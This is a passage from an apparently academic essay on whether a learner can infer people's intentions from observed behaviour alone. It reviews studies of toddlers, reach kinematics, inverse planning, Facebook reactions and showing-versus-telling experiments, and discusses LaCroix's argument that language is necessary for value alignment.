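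They also argued that reinforcement learning could not produce convincing dialogue, because nobody could define a meaningful reward for it. The method behind the simulated backflip, in which people choose the better of two attempts, had already offered a possible solution in 2017. In 2022, OpenAI used a version of it for text. People ranked a model's answers, another model learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it later that year, although nobody had defined a good conversation mathematically.

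Landgrebe and Smith were right about many of the systems of their time. They complained that chatbots gave bland replies such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as conversations went on. They thought these faults would keep any sane user from having a long-term relationship with XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot. They did expect machines to become useful for narrow tasks such as booking a haircut.

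Systems have since improved far beyond this. In a 2024 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people exchanged text messages with a partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for actual people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Newer models can follow a conversation for hours and refer back to its beginning.

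A five-minute test does not show that a machine has mastered dialogue in general, so Landgrebe and Smith could still say that none has. But they used the three hurdles to explain why chatbots were bland and incoherent, and machines have largely overcome those faults even though dialogues still vary as much and leave much of their meaning implicit. Quine may even have been right that words never fully determine what a speaker means, but people and machines converse anyway. Someone who argues that observation leaves intentions underdetermined should therefore be careful about predicting what a machine that only observes will fail to do.

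### Finding intent in court

Proof may also be too high a standard. Nobody has proved mathematically that people can learn one another's intentions by talking, and few consider this a problem. Courts regularly decide what someone intended without requiring mathematical proof or a confession.

In the fifteenth century, the English judge Thomas Brian held that courts could not try a man's thoughts, because not even the devil knew them. In 1885, Lord Justice Bowen took the opposite view, that the state of a man's mind was as much a fact as the state of his digestion. Modern courts side with Bowen. A woman on trial for poisoning her husband may refuse to answer questions, and a jury can still convict her if she bought the poison under a false name, insured his life and cancelled his dental appointment for the following week.

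Juries also need an assumption about how people's actions relate to their aims, and lawmakers have argued about how strong it should be. Under an old rule, courts presumed that people intend the natural consequences of their actions. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a jury in England and Wales does not have to infer intention just because a result was a natural consequence of an action, and must consider all the evidence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the United States Supreme Court rejected an instruction that jurors could have taken as requiring them to presume intention. Jurors may still infer intention if the evidence convinces them.

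Courts are weaker evidence against the anthropologists than they first appear, because much of what a jury hears is speech, including text messages and the testimony of people who talked to the defendant. Courts can also avoid the hardest distinctions. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a killer intended to cause death if death was a virtually certain result of his actions and he knew this. A jury could therefore find that both the assassin and the paid man at the pump intended the deaths, although under the working definition the paid man did not.

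A conviction also does not show that the jury was right, since the court is not told the correct answer afterwards. The practice shows that societies consider inference from conduct reliable enough to send people to prison. To measure that reliability, researchers need cases in which they know the intention independently of the conduct.

The claim that a learner confined to observation cannot know an intention therefore has a different status in each of its three senses:

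| Sense of "cannot" | What would establish it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It is logically impossible | A contradiction in the idea that someone knows an intention from observation alone | Nobody has shown one. Anscombe's onlooker, who can tell without asking what someone sitting in a chair is doing, is an apparent counterexample. |
| The data do not identify the intention | Two possible intentions that make every available record equally probable | Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version for reward functions when the learner assumes nothing about the planner, but it applies to answers too. With stronger assumptions, the result depends on the record and on which intentions are possible. No general proof favours dialogue. |
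| Learners that only observe make too many mistakes | Error rates on particular tasks, compared with those of learners that can ask | No theorem settles this. It depends on the task, the record and the cost of a mistake, and researchers have to measure it. |

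## How well intention can be inferred without asking

Researchers usually measure how often observers misjudge an intention by assigning the intention themselves. For example, they tell someone to reach for a bottle in order to drink, then test whether a viewer or a program can work out the instruction from a film. They can also compare the observer's guess with something the person did next, or ask the person what they intended. Researchers did not ask in the main experiments on toddlers, hand movements and Facebook comments.

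### Toddlers and failed attempts

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether children too young to explain other people's behaviour could tell what someone was trying to do. He showed 40 toddlers aged 18 months five objects they had never seen before. One was a dumbbell-shaped toy that came apart with a firm pull. Ten toddlers watched an adult pull it apart. Another ten watched him appear to try, but one hand slipped off the end each time, so they never saw it come apart. This second group also saw him fail with the other objects. For example, he missed a button with a stick and dropped a string of beads just outside a cup. The adult said nothing about the task and did not look disappointed.

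Each toddler then had 20 seconds with each object. Those who had seen the adult fail did what he had seemed to be attempting in 80 per cent of trials, about as often as those who had seen him succeed (76 per cent). Meltzoff also tested ten toddlers who saw the adult handle the objects in other ways and ten who saw no demonstration. Those two groups did the same things in 20 and 24 per cent of trials, which shows how often toddlers would do them without seeing them attempted. The toddlers who had seen the failures needed little trial and error, and took about five seconds on average to complete each act.

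Meltzoff then showed the slipping dumbbell to 60 more toddlers. Half saw a person's hands slip off, and half saw a machine with pincers that made much the same movements. Afterwards, 60 per cent of those who had watched the person pulled the toy apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who had watched the machine. He concluded that toddlers already understand people, but not machines, in terms of goals and intentions.

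The toddlers may instead have learned something about the objects. Watching beads repeatedly touch the rim of a cup can give a child the idea of putting them in, whatever the adult wants. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this with 40 infants of about 19 months, again in groups of ten. One group saw each object before and after the adult used it successfully, but a screen hid his actions. These infants produced the intended result in 48 per cent of trials, compared with 54 per cent for infants who watched failed attempts. The difference was not significant.

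With groups of ten, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The 48 per cent was also not significantly higher than the 25 per cent for infants who had seen irrelevant handling. When Huang and colleagues counted only each infant's first action, those who had watched failures produced the intended result 32 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent after a full demonstration. This is awkward for Meltzoff, because an infant who had understood what the adult wanted should probably have done it straight away. Meltzoff's machine is his best evidence, because its pincers pulled at the toy much as the hands did, but he used it with only one of the five objects.

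Meltzoff also says in a footnote that the adult intended only to give the impression of trying to pull the toy apart. Under the working definition of intention, then, the toddlers who "understood" him were wrong, like a boy who parodies a fake wink because he thinks it is real. They had worked out what someone who moved like that would normally be trying to do. This is useful to know about people, and the toddlers seem to have learned it without being able to ask, but anyone who knows what movements normally mean can use them to deceive.

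### What a hand is about to do

The way a person reaches for a bottle may show what they intend to do with it. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) used cameras to track markers on the hands of 17 people as they reached for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. A program then classified the purpose of each reach from 16 measurements, such as wrist height, taken at ten points during the movement. It was right for 92.3 per cent of the reaches, when guessing would have been right about half the time.

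People did much worse. Eighteen viewers watched clips of 100 typical reaches, which stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and said what the person intended and how confident they were. Their average score was 0.608, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Roughly, this means that given one reach of each kind, their ratings would rank the two correctly 61 per cent of the time. Another 17 people watched all 256 reaches from which the typical ones came, and were right in 51.9 per cent of cases, no better than chance.

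The researchers identified the features that had influenced the first group. For example, viewers tended to guess pouring when the wrist stayed within about 14 centimetres of the table. The researchers used these features to choose 100 new clips that people should find easier, and a third group got 67.7 per cent right. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* reports a similar experiment, in which viewers got 74 per cent of the drinking clips and 73 per cent of the pouring clips right. People can therefore infer intention from some reaches, but we can't tell much from these scores about how often they can do so in daily life.

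In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) tried to make the task more like daily life. Their films showed a person's whole upper body from across a table as the person reached for a cup, either to drink from it or to move it. Half of the 30 viewers scored 50.8 per cent or less, and there was only very weak evidence that the group did better than chance. A preregistered online repeat with 50 people found strong evidence that viewers could not tell the two intentions apart.

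The actors wore hats that hid their eyes, so that viewers could not see whether they were looking at where they would put the cup. At a real dinner, the eyes would be visible, and so would an empty cup or a waiter trying to put down a plate. The experiment shows that arm movement without these clues helps people very little. Most people who watch a companion pick up a full cup of coffee will still guess correctly that she will drink it.

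In Cavallo's experiment, the program could distinguish the two intentions from the data, but most viewers could not tell them apart. A machine with good sensors may therefore recognise intentions that people miss. However, the program had only two intentions to choose between, and it had learned from reaches that the researchers had labelled. They knew the labels because they had told the participants what to do. In *Doing It Your Way*, which used the same arrangement, participants "were instructed" to grasp the bottle with one intention or another.

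The program could have managed without the instructions if the film had continued. A few seconds later, the bottle would have been at the person's mouth or tilted over the glass, and the program could have used this to label the earlier reach. A learner that watches people for long enough can get many labels this way without hearing a word. These labels record what people did next, which is often, but not always, what they intended to do.

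### From a path to a goal

In cognitive science, "inverse planning" means inferring a goal by asking which one would make the observed actions sensible. It is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a woman leaves her desk for either the kettle or the printer, and both seem equally likely. One corridor leads towards both, then forks left to the kettle and right to the printer. Until she reaches the fork, each step is equally probable for either goal, so watching her more carefully can't change the odds.

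Suppose that after the corridor divides, each step takes her towards her goal with probability 0.8 and in the other direction with probability 0.2, because she sometimes wanders over to talk to someone. One step to the left multiplies the odds on the kettle by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the steps are independent, three steps to the left make the odds 64 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires an assumption about the planner, and here it is that people mostly walk towards their goals, which hardly anyone would dispute.

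Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used inverse planning to model how people interpret the path of a simple animated figure that moves among obstacles towards one of several possible goals. They compared the model's conclusions with the judgements of people who watched the same animations. This comparison is a good test of whether the model reasons as people do, but it cannot show that either the model or the people are right about an intention, because the figure has no intentions and cannot be asked about them.

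The woman's path also shows only part of what she intends. Even when she is standing at the kettle, she may be making tea for herself, making it for a colleague who has had bad news, or putting off a difficult report. Each reason is a further answer to Anscombe's question "Why?", and all three lead her down the same corridor. If the tea is for her colleague, an observer will probably see her carry it to his desk later. It would be harder to tell whether she was thirsty or avoiding work, since she would drink the tea in either case.

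### Healing and hurting

In *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005), the philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod used Robert Louis Stevenson's Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde to separate the immediate aim of a movement from the intention behind it. Jekyll cuts into a body with a scalpel to cure a patient, and Hyde makes the same movement to cause pain. An observer might well see from the movement of the hand that each man wants to make a cut of a certain depth in a certain place. But if the movement is the same for both, it cannot show which of them wants to cure the patient.

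*Perceiving what you intend to do from what you do* (Quesque and Coello, 2015) explains that Jacob and Jeannerod distinguished motor intentions from social intentions. A motor intention is the effect a person wants an action to have on the surroundings, such as moving a glass to the middle of the table. A social intention is the effect the person wants it to have on someone else. They accepted that observers could infer motor intentions from movements, but argued that observers could not infer social intentions, because the same motor intention can accompany several social intentions. Someone may move the glass to make room for her elbows or to let a friend reach it.

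Experimenters have tested whether people's intentions affect how they move their hands. In an early study, Cristina Becchio and colleagues asked people to put an egg-shaped object either into a hollow base or into a partner's open hand. The movements towards the hand took longer and followed a more curved path. Jacob objected that a hand is a more complicated place to put something than a base, which could explain the difference without any social intention.

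Quesque and Coello describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants moved a wooden peg to the centre of a table, knowing in advance whether they or a partner would next have to move it as fast as possible. The first movement had the same starting point, end point and object in both cases, but people moved more slowly and lifted the peg higher when it was for the partner. In a later version, they lifted it higher still when the partner sat on a seat that raised his eyes by five centimetres. Viewers who saw only an arm on film could distinguish pegs placed for a partner from pegs placed for the person's own use.

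A movement can reveal a social intention when people adjust it, perhaps without noticing, for someone else's benefit. The experimenters decided who would take the next turn, and the viewers had to distinguish only two cases and did not have to say why anyone would want to help the partner. Hyde also seems unlikely to adjust his cut to make his intention easier to read, though a cruel surgeon may move differently from a kind one in some way that nobody has measured.

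Jacob and Jeannerod's Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde make the same movements with a scalpel, but an observer who also saw their surroundings would learn more. An anaesthetist, a consent form and a waiting ambulance suggest an operation, while a locked cellar and a screaming victim suggest Mr Hyde. The example is therefore a strong argument against inferring intention from movement alone, but a weak one against inferring it from a full record of the evening. It becomes stronger if both men are competent surgeons at the same hospital, but one operates because the patient needs it and the other because he is paid for each operation. Hospital records might show that the second operates suspiciously often on patients who would have recovered anyway, but they could not settle every case, and he may believe that he is helping all his patients.

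Some neurons in monkeys are active both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another animal or a person do so. After neuroscientists discovered these "mirror neurons" in the 1990s, some proposed that people understand an action, including the intention behind it, by silently rehearsing it in their own motor system. Jacob and Jeannerod were arguing against this theory. In *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, Jacob (2008) argues that rehearsing a movement is not enough to reveal the intention that caused it. He thinks the observer's brain first represents the intention, and the mirror neurons then help to predict which movement would carry it out.

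An experiment Jacob describes suggests that background knowledge matters even to a monkey. When a hand reached behind a screen, the monkey's mirror neurons responded if the monkey knew that an object was there, but not if it knew that there was nothing there. Adenzato, Becchio and colleagues distinguish "action-intention" from "aim-intention". They argue that people recognise others' action-intentions partly through the mechanisms behind their own, but that social aims involve activity in a different area of the brain.

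If people understood a reach by rehearsing it, someone watching another person reach for a drink might tense the muscle that opens the mouth. Rutkowska and colleagues measured this muscle in their first experiment and found no reliable difference between reaches to drink and reaches to move the cup. But they also found none when the viewers watched the actors drink, so the measurement may not have been sensitive enough.

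### Apes and stone tools

Researchers cannot ask wild apes what they want, so Catherine Hobaiter and Richard Byrne, who studied the gestures of chimpanzees in Uganda, looked at what made a chimpanzee stop gesturing. If a chimpanzee holds out an arm to another, keeps holding it out as the other approaches, and stops when the other starts grooming it, it probably wanted to be groomed. A single case could be a coincidence, but researchers can check whether the same outcome follows many uses of the gesture.

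Researchers can use this method to identify a chimpanzee's goals without needing it to accept a description of what it is doing, but they have no independent way to check their conclusions. The outcome that satisfies the animal is both their evidence for what it wanted and their only standard for judging whether they are right. A chimpanzee that gave up because it was bored would also look satisfied. Researchers can reduce the risk of such mistakes by comparing many animals and occasions, but they can never ask a chimpanzee whether they got it right.

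An anthropologist might point out that the chimpanzees are in something like a dialogue. When the second animal does the wrong thing, the first can gesture again, which resembles the correction that Suchman found missing from the photocopier. The researcher is like the learner with the hidden microphone. Watching a solitary chimpanzee would reveal much less about what its gestures were for.

Archaeologists are in a worse position because the people they study are dead and usually left only objects, with no film of what they did. They can still infer a good deal about immediate aims. If they fit the flakes from a block of flint back together, they can see the order in which someone struck them off and what shape the person was working towards. A half-finished blade with a bad break is a bit like Meltzoff's dumbbell, since the attempt points to an intended result that never existed. Traces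 of wear may show whether people used finished blades to cut hide or wood.

It is much harder to infer why someone buried a usable stone blade in a grave than how its maker meant to shape it. The British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes argued in 1954 that, without written records, it is relatively easy to infer from objects how people made them, harder to infer how they lived from day to day, harder still their social and political institutions, and hardest their religious ideas. The marks on the blade are evidence of the maker's immediate aim, but the purpose of the burial depends on beliefs that may have left no other trace, and several explanations may fit the grave equally well.

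### The Thick Machine

*The Thick Machine*, an anthropological study by Munk, Knudsen and Jacomy (2022), tested a neural network on the kind of meaning that interested Geertz. It used the five reactions Facebook introduced in 2016 as alternatives to the "like": love, haha, wow, sad and angry. People use these in different ways, and a laughing face can express amusement, sarcasm or despair. The study compared interpreting them to telling a wink from a twitch. The researchers trained the network to predict, from a person's comment, which reaction that person had chosen, then asked human players to do the same.

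They started with 25 million posts and 128 million comments that they had collected from public Facebook pages in Denmark in January 2018. They kept only posts and comments of at least 50 characters, and only comments by people who had also reacted to the post. Love was by far the most common reaction, so they deleted comments at random until all five reactions were equally common. That left 175,000 comments, 35,000 for each reaction, so a player who guessed blindly would be right 20 per cent of the time.

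The network received each comment as a list of words with a number for each. The number was higher if the word appeared often in that comment but was unusual in the others. The network could not use the order of the words, so it could not distinguish "not sad, just angry" from "not angry, just sad". The researchers trained it on 80 per cent of the comments and tested it on the rest, where it was right 51 per cent of the time. More training data helped considerably, but making the network much larger improved its accuracy by only two percentage points.

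The human players were trained ethnographers from the researchers' own laboratory who used Facebook themselves. Over five days, they played on a home-made arcade machine that showed them the text without names, profile pictures or the rest of the discussion. Munk and colleagues withheld this context because the network didn't have it either. The players made 188 guesses about the reactions and got 52 per cent right.

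The network and the players also made some of the same mistakes. Both guessed "angry" for 22 per cent of the comments whose authors had chosen "sad". When the author had chosen "haha", the players guessed "angry" 16 per cent of the time and the network 15 per cent. Both confused "love" with "angry" very rarely, if at all. But the players recognised 82 per cent of the "love" reactions and only 25 per cent of the "wow" reactions, while the network's accuracy varied less between reactions. The players guessed "love" too often, probably because they were used to seeing it often on Facebook and did not adjust to a game in which it was no more common than the other reactions.

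The figures for the players are very rough. With only 188 guesses, chance could easily move a score of 52 per cent by seven points in either direction, and each reaction came up only about 38 times. The players were also few and unusual, and the researchers had removed most of what people use to interpret a comment. Someone who knew the commenter, or could read the rest of the thread, would probably have done better. The experiment shows that a simple network can match people given equally little information, but not that it can interpret Danes' comments as well as their friends can.

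Munk and colleagues described three versions of the game, and accuracy was not their main concern. The first is to react as the Facebook users did, which they associated with the ethnoscientists whom Geertz criticised. The second is to imitate the human players, including their mistakes. The third is to find comments with several layers of meaning, where an ethnographer would want to start work. The network's failures are useful in this third version because they help to locate such comments.

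A few randomly picked examples show the model's successes and failures. It correctly predicted "love" for someone delighted by the "Christmas present of the century", and "angry" for someone who answered a post about stocks of road salt by saying that people should learn to drive. These comments need little interpretation. Another person responded to a story about the Danish prince's complaints over his title by calling him "King Carrot" and offering to swap problems with him. The model predicted "angry", but the person had chosen "haha", which could have expressed scorn, real amusement or both.

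In another failure, the network predicted "love" for someone who had chosen "haha" when saying that they would definitely run through a pile of autumn leaves because of the fabulous sound. Munk and colleagues suggest that the person may have felt childish and laughed so that nobody would take the confession too seriously, but say they do not know. The wrong prediction identified a case that an ethnographer could follow up, but someone still had to interpret the reaction.

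The idea is attractive, but a wrong prediction can have many causes. The network may have failed because it ignored word order, or because a person pressed the wrong button. The researchers also acknowledge that other methods were already better at detecting satire. The network was wrong about half the time, so an ethnographer would have had about 17,000 failures to start from among the 35,000 test comments. Comments on which several different models disagreed, or which confused people who could see the whole discussion, might have been more useful. The researchers did not test whether ethnographers found more to interpret in the failures than in the successes.

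The experiment treated the button each commenter pressed as the "true" answer. This is a better standard than a stranger's opinion, because the commenter made the choice, but nobody asked what the commenter meant by it. If someone pressed "haha" in despair, a network that predicted "haha" would be marked correct without detecting the despair. Even a perfect score would show only that the network could predict one piece of behaviour from another, and the laughing face would still need interpreting, much like the eyelid.

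*The Thick Machine* stated in 2022 that it was not yet feasible for a machine to write an interpretation of a cultural text. Language models now do this on request. They also take account of word order, and can read the post and the rest of the discussion along with the comment. They would very likely score above 51 per cent on the same test, but a higher score would still not show what the commenters meant by their reactions.

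### Screens, cameras and choices

Newer systems can also work from a much richer record than a list of words. In 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues described "general user models", which use records such as screenshots to build up a set of statements about what a person knows and wants. Screenshots can show what someone reads, which sentences they delete and what they search for afterwards. They can also show the person's messages, so the record includes what people say as well as what they do. If a woman emails a friend that she is going to resign on Friday, a model that reads the email has little to infer.

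If a model infers, without asking, that a woman intends to resign on Friday, researchers can easily check by showing her that statement and asking whether it is true. This tests intention much more directly than predicting a click does, though it depends on her answering honestly and accurately. It also brings dialogue back into the process, but only after the model has made its guess.

Researchers are also testing whether models can infer a person's goal from camera footage from wearable devices such as smart glasses. They hope the glasses could offer help before the wearer asks. Suppose a man opens his fridge and stands looking into it. He may want milk, he may be deciding what to cook, or he may have forgotten why he came into the kitchen. To score a model's prediction, somebody has to know which of these is correct.

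If the researchers had told the man at the fridge to look for milk, they would know his intention, but they would be testing the model on someone acting out an instruction, as Cavallo and colleagues did with the bottle. Without an instruction, people are often less clear about what they are looking for. If the researchers waited to see what he took, they could still mistake his original intention, because he might have gone for milk, found none and taken a beer. Asking him at the time would be the simplest way to distinguish a change of mind from the original plan, though the question might interrupt him or prompt him to form a plan he did not have.

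Some models avoid the problem of inferring intentions by predicting choices instead. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues made Centaur by further training a language model on the choices that large numbers of people had made in psychology experiments. The experimenters had recorded what each participant chose, so the model's predictions can be checked without asking anyone about their intentions. In many such experiments people earn points or money, so the experimenters already know roughly what the participants are trying to get.

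Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people their goals. A model trained on shopping records might correctly predict that a woman will buy flour. She could be planning to bake a birthday cake or to make paste for her daughter's papier-mâché volcano. If the shop had run out of flour, the model would have to infer her plan to choose between suggesting a ready-made cake and a tube of glue. The rest of her basket might be enough for that, particularly if it included candles.

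## What dialogue adds to observation

The shop could also ask the woman what the flour is for. Few people would deny that this would help, but the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024) that language is necessary for "robust value alignment". This roughly means getting a machine's objectives to match people's values even when the values and the situation are complicated. If he is right, a machine that only watched people might learn simple tasks such as fetching coffee, but people could not rely on it to manage their affairs.

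### From useful to necessary

Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, who may not do what the principal wants. In one of LaCroix's examples, a car owner takes a faulty car to a mechanic, who says that several parts need replacing. The owner wants to pay only for necessary work, while the mechanic may want to sell as much work as possible. An earlier draft, LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, sets out the argument in steps that come down to four premises and a conclusion:

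1. Principal–agent problems arise mainly because one party knows something the other does not.
2. Value alignment problems have the same structure, with a person as the principal and a machine as the agent.
3. Solving such a problem takes some means of transferring information, and the more complicated the missing information is, the more powerful the means must be.
4. Language is uniquely powerful at transferring information.
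5. So value alignment requires language once it becomes complicated enough.

LaCroix supports the first premise with an argument from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that the mechanic's greed harms the owner only because he knows things she doesn't. If she knew everything he knew, she could offer a contract that paid him only for the necessary repairs. Two parties can also fail when they want exactly the same thing. Suppose one player thinks of a number, the other has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. They will usually lose unless the first player can tell the second the number.

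LaCroix acknowledges that the result about contracts holds in an economic model but may not in the real world. The result also depends on someone being able to enforce the contract, which may be difficult if the agent is a very capable machine.

The second premise covers two situations. In the garage, the agent has the private information, because the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car, whereas in the guessing game the principal has it. A machine trying to learn someone's intention is like the player who has to guess. A shared language may not help much in the garage, since the mechanic can lie in perfect English, and the owner might learn more by looking at the worn brake pads herself. This is not a counterexample, because LaCroix claims only that language is necessary.

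His case for the fourth premise rests on compositionality. The meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are combined, so people can express an unlimited number of wishes with a limited vocabulary. A speaker can say "Feed the cat at six unless my sister has already been" in a few seconds. To convey the same instruction by example, the speaker would have to feed the cat on some evenings and not on others, and the observer might not notice that this depended on the sister's visits.

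But the fact that language is the best means available does not make it necessary. LaCroix would need to show that some values are too complicated for every other means of transferring information, including several used together. People can demonstrate what they want, nod, frown, push a robot's arm away or switch the robot off. In the guessing game, the first player could hold up seven fingers. LaCroix could reply that a number is simple to convey and that his claim is about complicated values. But he does not say where simple values end, and if "robust" alignment means alignment that only language can achieve, his conclusion is true by definition.

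LaCroix's second argument starts from the failure of early artificial intelligence, in which programmers wrote a rule for every action. The rules were too rigid for a messy world. Modern systems learn how to act, but designers still fix the objective in advance, and LaCroix thinks this is rigid in the same way. He considers inverse reinforcement learning a possible exception, since it learns the objective from behaviour, but objects that many reward functions fit the same behaviour and that people do not act optimally. Both objections are true, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises the same difficulty for learning from what people say.

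Speed is a better argument for dialogue. A person can state a preference much faster than an observer can infer it, and in an emergency there may be no time to collect examples. A paramedic cannot study a patient's choices for years to find out whether he would refuse a blood transfusion, but she can ask him or, if he is unconscious, look for a card in his wallet. Language may be necessary in practice when time is this short. But if she finds a card, she learns his preference without any dialogue.

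LaCroix also makes a weaker claim, that language is at least "highly valuable" for aligning values, and the experiments support this much better than the stronger one. He doubts that current language models can supply what is missing, because he regards their output as literally meaningless. But he allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough to solve some forms of misalignment. Researchers can test whether it is enough for a given task.

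### Instruction, description and exchange

The card in the wallet shows why the kind of language a machine receives matters. The subtitle of *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) names two kinds, instructions and descriptions. Unlike dialogue, neither requires the listener to say anything.

Suppose a woman goes away for a week and leaves a machine in charge of her garden. "Water the tomatoes every evening at six" tells the machine what to do, while "I want the tomatoes to survive, but water is expensive" describes what she values. If it rains one evening, a machine that has only the instruction will water the tomatoes anyway, while one that has the description can leave them alone. The description helps less when the leaves start to droop, because she has not said how much she would pay to save a plant. A machine that can phone her will find out, and may also learn that she meant only the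 tomatoes in the greenhouse.

That last discovery is an example of the repair that Suchman valued in conversation. The following invented conversation contains two repairs. A woman takes a suitcase down from the wardrobe and puts it on the bed. Her husband assumes she is packing for a trip and starts ironing her shirts. "I'm not going anywhere," she says. "I'm lending it to Ruth." When he offers to put the shirts away, she tells him to leave them out because Ruth is borrowing them too.

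His guesses were sensible but wrong, and Ruth could correct each within seconds because he showed her what he thought, first by ironing and then by making an offer. If he had silently concluded that she was leaving for a conference, he might have believed it all evening. He still doesn't know why she needs a suitcase, but he may not need to know if he only wants to help.

Wallis (2021), in *Mind Reading at Work*, argues that machines should rely on this kind of correction instead of building an accurate model of the other person's mind. In one of his examples, a customer asks whether a shop sells stamps, and the shopkeeper replies, "first or second class?" Instead of answering the question, the shopkeeper has guessed that the customer wants to buy stamps, and the customer follows without effort. If the guess were wrong, the customer would say so.

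Another of Wallis's examples is a system that takes pizza orders. A caller asks for "absolutely no olives". The word "absolutely" is stronger than it needs to be, so the system guesses that the caller may have an allergy and asks whether olive oil is all right. The caller says "sure", in a tone that suggests the question is strange, and the system explains that it was checking for allergies. The evidence for an allergy was weak, but correcting the wrong guess took only one question.

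Wallis concludes that recognising people's intentions is unreliable, and that conversation works anyway because it has a robust way of repairing mistakes. He illustrates his design but does not test how often callers would correct the system. He assumes that people feel compelled to sort out misunderstandings as long as they treat the machine like a person, but a caller who is hungry and in a hurry may just hang up.

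### Showing and telling

Several experiments compare language with behaviour directly. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) designed a game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but the learner could not see the values. Circles added points, squares subtracted them and triangles were worth nothing, while the colour showed how many points a circle or square added or subtracted. A teacher who could see the values watched each round, then helped the learner either by playing the same round or by sending messages. The learner could not reply.

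Sumers and colleagues also varied what the teachers saw. Some saw the values and the learner's display side by side. Others saw only the values, so they did not know what shapes or colours the learner was looking at. After ten rounds, the 164 pairs had these average scores:

| What the teacher saw | Teaching by showing | Teaching by telling |
|---|---|---|
| Values, shapes and colours | 98 | 100 |
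| Values only | 105 | 59 |

Learners who played without a teacher also averaged 59, and players who could see the values for themselves averaged 168. So showing did as well as telling when the teacher and learner saw the same things, and much better when they did not. Teachers who could not see the shapes sent messages such as "top left corner is the best", which did not help when the next round had a different layout.

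The teachers who played the round without seeing the shapes did not know that the most valuable objects were, say, pink circles, but the learner inferred this from watching the robot collect them. The teachers could not have put this information into words, which suggests that language cannot always convey what behaviour does.

Demonstrations were also ambiguous. When a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner cannot tell whether it is valuable because it is pink, round, or both. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of every colour. Only those whose teachers could write about the shapes and colours correctly weighted the combination that was worth most.

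To find out when this weakness matters, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, made the rules harder. The shapes now differed in colour, outline and whether they were solid or hollow, which gave eight kinds, each worth either +1 or −1. A simple rule might be that all blue shapes were good, and a harder one that solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones were good. After ten rounds, the learners said what they thought each kind was worth.

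In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, learners who received messages knew more of the values than learners who watched demonstrations, and the advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Those who watched tended to settle on a rule simpler than the real one. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, they might decide that all triangles were good.

A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the shapes and colours from some of the teachers. Every method worked for the simple rules, though teachers who had to write without seeing the shapes took longer to convey them. For the harder rules, only messages from teachers who could see the shapes still worked well. Teachers found the harder rules easy to demonstrate, but their learners found them difficult to work out.

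These results show that language is often the easier way to convey a complicated rule, but not that it is necessary. A learner who remembered every object that the teacher had collected or avoided could probably have worked out the harder rules from ten demonstrations. The difficulty lay in remembering and combining the examples, which a computer does better than a person. However, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern in simulated agents, with demonstration working better on easy tasks and language on difficult ones. The advantage of language is therefore not confined to people with limited memories.

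The teachers in these games were demonstrating for someone's benefit, unlike the people in an ordinary record of behaviour. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which first appeared in 2016, measured how much difference this makes. Participants moved across a grid with coloured tiles, and some had to show a learner which tiles were safe. They spent more of their moves on the coloured tiles, which the learner was unsure about. They also returned an average of 1.38 times to places they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for participants who were just doing the task. Looping back wastes time for someone who only wants to cross the grid, but an onlooker can infer from it that the tile is safe.

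Even standard inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores whether anyone is trying to teach it, learned more from the people who were trying to teach. A person who knows that a machine is watching can therefore make their goals easier to infer without saying anything. In the games with coloured shapes, the difference was probably small, because three-quarters of the demonstrations in the 2023 study simply achieved the highest possible score, so the teachers mostly did what they would have done if nobody had been watching.

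None of these experiments tested dialogue. If learners had been able to write "I can see pink circles and yellow squares", they might have helped the teachers who could not see the shapes. Sumers and colleagues note that one-way messages prevented this kind of repair, and that demonstration remains common in dance, sport and cooking even though all three have large specialised vocabularies.

### Combining words with actions

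People usually speak while they act, and their words and actions help explain each other. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that uses both. They tested it on puzzles in which a player wants one of four coloured gems. Locked doors often block the way, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The assistant watches the player take some steps, receives one instruction, such as a request for a red key, and must infer which gem the player wants.

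The calculation extends the one for the woman walking towards the kettle or the printer:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

The symbol ∝ means that the assistant multiplies the three numbers for each goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose all four gems are equally likely at first. The player's steps are four times as probable if she wants the red or blue gem as if she wants one of the others, and her words are four times as probable if she wants the red or yellow gem as if she wants one of the others. The weights are then 16 for red, 4 for blue, 4 for yellow and 1 for green. Red has a probability of 0.4 given either kind of evidence alone, and 16/25, or 0.64, given both.

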